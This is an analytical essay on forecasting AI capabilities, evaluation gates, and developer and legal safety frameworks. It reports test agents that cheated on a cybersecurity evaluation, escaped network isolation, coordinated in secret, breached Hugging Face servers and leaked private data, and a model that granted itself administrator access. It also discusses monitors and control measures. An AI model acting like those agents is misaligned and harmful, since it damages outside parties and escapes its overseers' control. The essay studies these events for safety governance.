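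Trends on the capability index have also broken. nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning later. If so, a forecaster who had watched OpenAI could have predicted that its rivals would speed up too (though probably not when), but the first developer to use a new method has no such example to forecast from.

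### The same mistake over 4x and over 64x

A developer that trains in 4x steps relies on the same kind of forecast for its safety buffer, but over a shorter distance. Growth from 1 to 64 units is three quadruplings, so a forecast that is wrong by e points per quadrupling is wrong by e after one 4x step and by 3e after the whole run.

Suppose the current model, at 1 unit, scores 20 on a test, and a score of 50 marks the threshold. The forecaster expects 9 points per quadrupling, but the true figure is 13.

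| Effective compute | Forecast score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 29 | 33 | 4 points |
| 16 units | 38 | 46 | 8 points |
| 64 units | 47 | 59 | 12 points |

The forecast of 47 is below 50, so a gate that used only this estimate would let the run start without new safeguards. The model would cross the threshold at about 24 units. A developer that tested at 4 units would find a score of 33 instead of 29. It would correct the slope to 13 and predict 46 at 16 units and 59 at 64, so it would know that the model was on course to cross the threshold after about a sixfold further increase in effective compute.

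This assumes that the developer treats the unexpected result as real. A difference of 4 points on a single test may be noise, and a company in the middle of an expensive run has an incentive to conclude that it is. A break in the trend is also worse than a constant error in slope, because if the extra gain came only after 16 units, the first two tests would match the forecast and make everyone more confident in it.

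### Ruling out small runs and planning ahead

A forecast doesn't need to be precise when it is far from the threshold. In the first table, a run to 4 units has a 0.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold if the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2. For a run to 1 unit, the chance is 1 percent even if the uncertainty is a factor of 4. Developers make many small training runs, and testing each one for help with bioweapons would be wasteful. They can clear most by forecast and spend the testers' time on the few that come close. The exception is a small model with unusual training data, so METR's template relies on its cheaper checks only for models without special training in biology or chemistry.

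Forecasts can also be useful for planning safeguards even when they have large errors. Suppose the threshold is five doublings of the time horizon away and the security needed for it takes 24 months to build. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the threshold is 35 months away and the work can wait for 11 months. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the threshold is about 17 months away and the developer should have started half a year ago. Even if the forecaster can't tell which pace will hold, the forecast gives the developer a good reason to start now. If the slower pace holds, the developer will have paid for its security 11 months early.

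## Finding out after the threshold has been crossed

If a forecast is too low or a test comes late, the developer has a model past the threshold but safeguards built for a weaker one. How much this matters depends on what happens before anyone notices and how much of it the developer can fix afterwards.

### What a developer can and can't undo

Theft of the weights is the hardest harm to repair, because locking down or deleting the original does not affect the thief's copy. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* lists more than 100 security controls against it, including a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the cap were 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take about 28 hours. That would give security staff a fair chance to notice and cut the connection, but only if the cap was in place before the theft began.

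A developer that releases a model without adequate safeguards can usually restrict access again, but users keep any instructions or attack code they have already obtained.

Harm during internal use or testing can be only partly reversible. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. A company can replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. But some of the agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and taking the dataset down would not remove copies that other people had already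 made.

Late discovery can also affect the model itself. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and that some were rewarded after doing so, which can reinforce the behavior. A developer that discovers this can return to an earlier checkpoint, but it loses the training done after that point.

### The Hugging Face incident

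The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Most were supposed to work alone, but they found ways to share discoveries and divide the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading public model at the time.

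OpenAI had signs of trouble nearly eight weeks before it understood them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and testing resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

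The buffer arithmetic leaves out this kind of evaluation lag. The leaders handling the July outage did not know what the team in May had seen. The information was behavior that staff noticed during training and testing, not a test score, and a schedule of capability tests has no obvious place for it.

Testing also helped cause the harm. To elicit a model's full abilities, testers switch off protections that customers' versions have and set very hard tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents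 breached Hugging Face.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. In Meta's case, an independent testing company had set up its environment incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. More frequent testing gives results sooner, but each additional test of hacking ability is another chance for the model to reach real systems if its isolation fails.

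The incident also raises a question about where OpenAI had set its threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in it, and OpenAI had rated that model High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Even a perfect forecast of when a model would reach Critical would not have led the company to protect its tests of Sol. Capability was only one of the conditions for the serious harm, which came from models that were capable enough to succeed, would act without authorization, and were running with reduced safeguards.

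### Astra and the summer pause

OpenAI released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra. The model took no part in the Hugging Face incident, but Axios reports that on 19 July, in a separate test, another internal model from the same family used material left behind by the earlier agents to give itself administrator access.

OpenAI had foreseen reaching the previous level, High. In January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would reach High in cybersecurity "soon", according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity High threshold* (2026), and in February OpenAI released the first model that it treated as being at that level. It had prepared similarly for High in biology in June 2025. Its August announcements about Critical rely on test results and expert judgment and cite no earlier forecast.

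Those results came quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes evaluations "over the past few days" and a conclusion, reached the night before, that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

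Because a Critical model needs safeguards even during development, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It began introducing isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights, and it monitored every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing the release of one of its models over hacking concerns.

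The best-known part of the response was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The pause stopped some Astra training, but probably because of the Hugging Face incident, which involved other models, rather than the Astra tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the pause on 18 August, gives both Astra and the incident as reasons for slowing down. In September, however, OpenAI dated the pause to the period after the incident and said that its purpose was to harden the training systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, also connected it with the incident. If the pause began when OpenAI identified the cause of the incident on 20 July, it ended before the Astra result arrived.

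Other restrictions lasted longer. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence of alignment. Many other Astra workloads had yet to move to the new, more secure environments, and safety research was due to move first.

The new monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. According to OpenAI, this adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run the models rather than to update their weights), though the figure varies considerably between workloads. At 20 percent, a developer with a fixed supply of compute can do about a sixth less monitored work, because 100 units of work now take 120.

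On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report on the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, released their own investigation of the models' misalignment. Two days later OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so they could fix vulnerabilities. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners would get the most advanced hacking functions.

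The final classification was a judgment call. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The outside security lab Irregular found Astra much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, solving 86 of 226 challenges to Sol's 34. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the definition of Critical depends on attacks against hardened systems, someone with only Irregular's results could reasonably have chosen the lower level. By then OpenAI had been applying the stricter safeguards for more than three weeks, so the disagreement caused no delay.

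### If you cannot rule it out

That is the advantage of treating a model as if it has crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule it out, as OpenAI did on 7 August. Anthropic had done the same fifteen months earlier, in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined whether the model needed them.

When Anthropic released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 but that one of the next models might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began to implement the standard then. This was a loose forecast, with no date or probability, but it meant that Anthropic had safeguards ready to switch on when the tests of Opus 4 proved inconclusive. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, so the rule did not cover every new model.

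Treating Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold was a relatively small burden for Anthropic because the safeguards were narrow. Automated classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, particularly jailbreaks that would reliably yield long chains of such help. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic expected moderate extra computing costs and some mistaken refusals of legitimate questions. It kept the option of removing or adjusting the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

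In the running example, the best estimate of the threshold is 24 units of effective compute, with the same normal curve of errors as in the forecast gate. Suppose "ruled out" means at least 95 percent confidence that the model is below the threshold. If the estimate is uncertain by a factor of k, the rule requires the developer to have safeguards in place from 24 × k^(−1.64) units. A developer that waited for 95 percent confidence that the model was above the threshold would not act until 24 × k^(1.64) units.

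| When the developer acts | Threshold uncertain by a factor of 2 | Uncertain by a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unless 95% sure the model is below the threshold | 7.7 units | 2.5 units |
| Once crossing is more likely than not | 24 units | 24 units |
| Only when 95% sure the model is above it | 75 units | 235 units |

A developer that waited for proof would finish the run to 64 units without acting. Under the cautious rule, if the true threshold is 24 units and the uncertainty is a factor of 2, the safeguards take effect about 3.1x too early. That is roughly four months at 35x growth a year, or six months at 9x. If the uncertainty is a factor of 4, they take effect about eight months to a year too early.

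Most false alarms under this rule mean that the developer adds safeguards early, since a later model will probably need them anyway. The developer has a commercial reason to improve its tests, because better tests make k smaller and shorten the wait. It also has a commercial reason to interpret "ruled out" loosely. Neither company attached a percentage to its decision, so outsiders can't check how much doubt was enough to trigger safeguards.

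False alarms do much more harm when safeguards apply to training. A classifier that occasionally refuses a chemistry question is a nuisance, but losing a sixth of the output from monitored compute for six months is a serious handicap for a company in a close race. False alarms also affect users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defending against hackers and some long tasks unrelated to security.

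OpenAI now applies the same rule to individual alerts. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that had been the practice on 27 June, staff would have needed a positive reason to let the evaluation continue.

The rule is hardest to apply to automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for this ability. Unlike questions about nerve agents, which a developer can block without much effect on its other business, help with AI research is hard to block because the developer's own engineers use the model for it and dangerous use looks like ordinary use. To act as if the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have to restrict its most valuable internal tool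 or have security and oversight strong enough to make its use safe.

OpenAI's evaluation of Astra shows how thin the evidence for ruling out this threshold can be. OpenAI gave the model 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78 percent), which OpenAI judged to be below the score that would indicate High capability in AI self-improvement. Fixing a score beforehand makes the decision simpler, but each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, and Astra might solve another two or three with a better setup.

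The rule also depends on what "act" means. In the same month as its statement about AI research, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios reports that the company reasoned that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers continued. If a company won't pause, and the safeguards for a threshold don't exist yet, admitting that it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold changes very little.

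### In time for release, late for development

On one reading of what happened with Astra, the evaluation gate worked. The Signal (2026), a daily AI newsletter, wrote that OpenAI had stopped its own model "at the gate". OpenAI tested the model, got a worrying result, and restricted the work by the next day, without waiting for certainty. Further tests over the following 25 days confirmed the concern, and OpenAI released the model to the public only after adding safeguards. A company with a strong commercial interest in a quick launch accepted delays and heavy costs because of a capability test, which is what the early policies were meant to achieve.

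OpenAI may have found out too late. The Signal credits Astra with ten mathematical results that appeared the week before the announcement, so people were already using the model before OpenAI knew that it might be Critical. The weights also already existed, and OpenAI was still introducing stronger protection for them on 7 August, after the worrying tests. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads did not meet the new standard. If Astra already had the capability that the later tests confirmed, OpenAI had been developing the model without the safeguards that its own framework requires, for a period that nobody can now date exactly.

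The Signal also relays an objection from Mowshowitz, who pointed out that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models coordinated exploits. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the company's monitoring and internal communication than to its capability tests. Testing those models more often for hacking skill would not have helped if no one had acted on what the agents were visibly doing.

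The evidence suggests that the tests came in time for the release decision but late for storage and internal use. The delay may have done no lasting damage, since OpenAI's posts on Astra report no theft of its weights. That is partly due to the July accident involving Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to start hardening its research systems about two and a half weeks before the Astra result. Without that head start, OpenAI would have been even less prepared when the result arrived.

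Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 in 2025 were just as inconclusive as OpenAI's first tests of Astra. The cases turned out differently because Anthropic had expected, one model earlier, that its tests might soon give no clear answer. Anthropic also had the easier task, since it could add classifiers around a finished product, while OpenAI had to rebuild the environments in which it trained and tested its models. Anthropic's announcement tied the ASL-3 standard to the launch of Opus 4, whose weights already existed by then, so it is better evidence that the company protected the model's release than that it protected its development.

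The earlier success did not mean that Anthropic had solved the problem of harm during development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own report that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

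A forecast would not have needed to be very accurate to help OpenAI. The company understood the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and restarted its large run 39 days later, on 28 August. If it had decided in the spring that Critical was plausible within half a year, it could have done most of the work of those 39 days before the August tests, even if the forecast had been wrong by a couple of months. An early alarm would have meant a few months of extra monitoring and slower research. That would have been worthwhile even if Astra had turned out to be only High, because the same monitoring would probably have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

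OpenAI is taking this approach with its next biology threshold, Critical, which concerns help for experts trying to develop a new pathogen. It has started to develop four threat scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, partly to decide which abilities to test for. It is also listing safeguards for future models that may cross the threshold.

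## What company policies and laws require

OpenAI restricted work on Astra under a policy it had written and could rewrite. Other large developers also write their own policies and can change them, and new laws have only partly changed this. Several laws now require developers to publish a safety policy, and some require them to follow it. None sets how often developers must test a model during training, and only the European Union's code of practice gives forecasts of a model's risks any force.

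### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Under Anthropic's first policy, a test at every 4x increase in effective compute could stop a training run, while the forecasts made before each run were advisory. The versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026 instead required testers to estimate informally how results would change by the next round of testing. In version 2.2, Anthropic hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough for judging risk, but it specified no score or probability that would require a halt.

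Version 2.2 also limited new training runs when an existing model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have. Staff had to compare the new model with the existing one during pretraining and pause once the new model reached the same effective compute. For example, if tests had shown that a model trained with 24 units of effective compute was past the threshold, a new run could approach 24 units but had to pause there until the security was ready. Because the rule relied on a model already found to be past the threshold, staff didn't need to forecast where the threshold was, but the rule couldn't help with the first model to cross it.

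Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy no longer sets a fixed interval in effective compute. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss whether it has crossed any threshold and whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also review decisions to use the riskiest new models internally between reports. A public release of a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis.

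Since a report can describe models as they stood 30 days before publication, the latest full report can be seven months out of date when the next one appears. In seven months, effective compute grows 3.6x at a rate of 9x a year, and about 8x at 35x a year. Anthropic still tests individual models and publishes safety reports when it releases them, but growth in effective compute no longer obliges it to test.

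In 2024 Anthropic defended rough predictions on the ground that capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, now lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A test tied to scale is the natural precaution against such changes, so it is odd that the company gave it up.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

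Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explains that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

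This undermined one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. It could add safeguards to its own models while unsure whether they had crossed one, as it did with Claude Opus 4, but being unable to rule it out was a weak argument for persuading others. Anthropic also found that political priorities had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that federal action on safety was slow.

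Anthropic had met the ASL-3 safety level at reasonable cost, but the protections it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites a report from the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

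A collective action problem underlies all this. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

These reasons explain the weaker "then" much better than the weaker "if". A company that pauses for a long time falls behind rivals that keep going. A test at every 4x increase takes staff time and may cause a short delay, whatever rivals do. Ambiguous results are a reason to build better tests, or to act as if the model had crossed the threshold, which Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic's better argument against a fixed schedule is its older one, that a tight schedule had led teams to test often rather than well. But that argument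 favors a longer interval or a lighter test, and the company could have kept one of those.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are among the recommendations. One applies once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It calls for a developer to make a strong argument that even state-backed groups could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

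It does promise to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research.

In one, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay anything.

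Neither promise to delay applies if one rival is two months behind and nobody outside that company knows how good its safeguards are. This may well be the usual case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Both promises also depend on a forecast about competitors. To know whether a competitor will "soon" have a highly capable model, Anthropic has to predict the results of training runs whose size, data and methods it can't see, which is harder than predicting the results of its own.

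### Was it ever a commitment?

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the rewrite in a personal capacity. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset people, but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

Critics in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* object to what people were led to expect. One recalls that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation on the subject, called the policy an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. This commenter exempts Karnofsky, whose remarks had seemed consistent over time. Another disagrees with that exemption because Karnofsky wrote the paper on if-then commitments. The 2023 discussion in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*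 quotes Anthropic as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to comply.

As Karnofsky says, a footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for government regulation.

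But the footnote allowed an exit only under a certain condition, and by Anthropic's own account that condition had not been met by February 2026. The company rewrote the policy before the condition was met instead of using the exit. That may have been sensible, but a careful reader of the old text would have expected the commitments to last until a competitor acted as the footnote described.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes a position between the two. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the new reports for their transparency, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The argument about honesty is a persuasive defense of dropping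 a promise to pause, because an evaluation gate gives false reassurance if everyone inside the company knows that it won't act on the result. That argument is a weaker defense of dropping the test schedule, since the only missed deadline in Anthropic's 2024 review was a round of tests that finished three days late.

### A threshold met by expectation

The 2026 policy still uses forecasts. Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9x in a year, it would grow 81x.

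Version 2.2 already counted "observed or projected" growth, with a threshold of about 1,000x in a year. Anthropic has since changed the baseline and the required pace, and it revised the definition again in July 2026. The threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, because progress would then have no clear reason to keep accelerating. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

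On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. In the third version it said it had concluded that it met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

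Anthropic had therefore used a forecast to settle an "if" that tests had left open. Its August Risk Report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the report's private figures that the factor was 1.97. With a baseline of 9x growth a year, a factor of 1.97 gives 76x and a factor of 2 gives 81x, a difference much smaller than the likely error in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking they had not.

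Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind or when it expected them.

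It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states. Version 3.4 lists ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal tests for jailbreaks, and reports with outside review. The stricter duties, including the promises to delay, depend on Anthropic having a highly capable model or being about to develop one. Although the company has met the threshold, perhaps none of its models has, since Anthropic wrote the day before the filing that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it.

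Lotz reports that Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work, and that no incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. The six-week delay served the purpose of a forecast gate, because it came before the training run and gave the safeguards time to catch up. But the delay was voluntary, as nothing published so far would have required it. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit.

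### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the grades

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, dropped the old rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't already cover. Such deployments can include a powerful agent used only inside the company. Staff therefore have to make a rough forecast to decide whether a full assessment is due, but they don't need a probability or a formal method. The tests then determine whether the threshold has been reached.

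The framework can halt training at the Critical level, which OpenAI applied to Astra. OpenAI also has an exception like the one in Anthropic's footnote. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, as long as it publicly acknowledges the change and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

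Google DeepMind replaced its 6x rule in February 2025, in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It now plans to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might be an exceptional advance. It may test more often, or change the alert level, if the pace of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. Where appropriate, it also assesses before and during training how likely a model is to have a dangerous capability. Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" in April 2026.

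An adjustable schedule is a reasonable response to uneven progress, such as the faster fall in loss in 2026, but an outsider can't tell whether the developer really tests more when progress speeds up. A company can hardly break a promise to test "regularly" because, unlike "every 6x", it sets no specific interval.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, including how often a company commits to run tests. Overall scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify the capability at which they would pause development.

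The grades assess written policies, so a company that tests constantly but promises little scores badly, while one that misses the strict schedule it promised may still score well. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. Since 2023, the three leading companies have all moved away from setting test frequency with numbers that an auditor could check and toward using their own judgment.

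### Trigger points in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses planned compute as an early trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or of learning that it will. Developers can forecast compute well because they know how many chips they have reserved, but this forecast covers the size of the training run, not the model's capabilities.

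The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must run quick evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose these points themselves, for instance by time, training compute, stage of development or level of user access, and must describe and justify them in their safety framework. They must also complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

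The code also requires signatories to forecast their models' capabilities. They divide each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer could meet this requirement with an estimate of "between six months and two years from now" and not change its plans.

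A stronger provision allows signatories to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or if a signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it has to take measures before proceeding. This comes close to making training conditional on a forecast, although the signatory makes the forecast and decides what counts as acceptable.

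The code's tiers must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements to the model, incomplete elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. This margin must cover h and at least part of the growth in r and g in the buffer condition, B ≥ r × g × h. The code doesn't give numbers, so a signatory could justify a margin of 2x or 30x.

### State laws and federal access

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's own promises enforceable. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have begun training one and intend to use that much. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively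 internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a test interval, a forecast or a halt to training. But if a company promised in its framework to test at every 4x scale-up and then trained to 16x without testing, it would be breaking the law. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise made in the policy.

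New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law that takes effect at the same time as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who sees the training logs could check whether a company ran its tests when it had promised to. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, well under 1 percent of the cost of developing a leading model.

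US federal policy focuses on the release of models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. The government can evidently act quickly on a finished model, but a review that begins 30 days before release comes after training and probably after weeks of internal use.

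| Text | What triggers a test | Role of forecasts | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | 4x effective compute or three months | Advisory, before each run | Training and release |
| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | 4x effective compute or six months | Informal, to the next round | Training and release |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | No fixed compute interval | Can meet the AI research threshold | Delays promised only in two competitive situations |
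| OpenAI, second framework (2025) | A plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | Implied in that judgment | Release at High, training at Critical |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.1 | Regular, at a frequency it can adjust | Where appropriate | Release and some internal use |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Points the developer chooses and justifies | Required for the next risk tier | Training, release and use |
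| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Not required | Release and extensive internal use |
| US access arrangement (2026) | A planned release | Not required | Release |

Anthropic's chief executive now wants Congress to regulate the development of AI as well as its release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way of governing the pace of the whole frontier. The last two would restrict development itself. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. A legal limit on pace would bind Anthropic's competitors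 too, which would address the company's main objection to binding itself.

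## When testing is enough and when a forecast is needed

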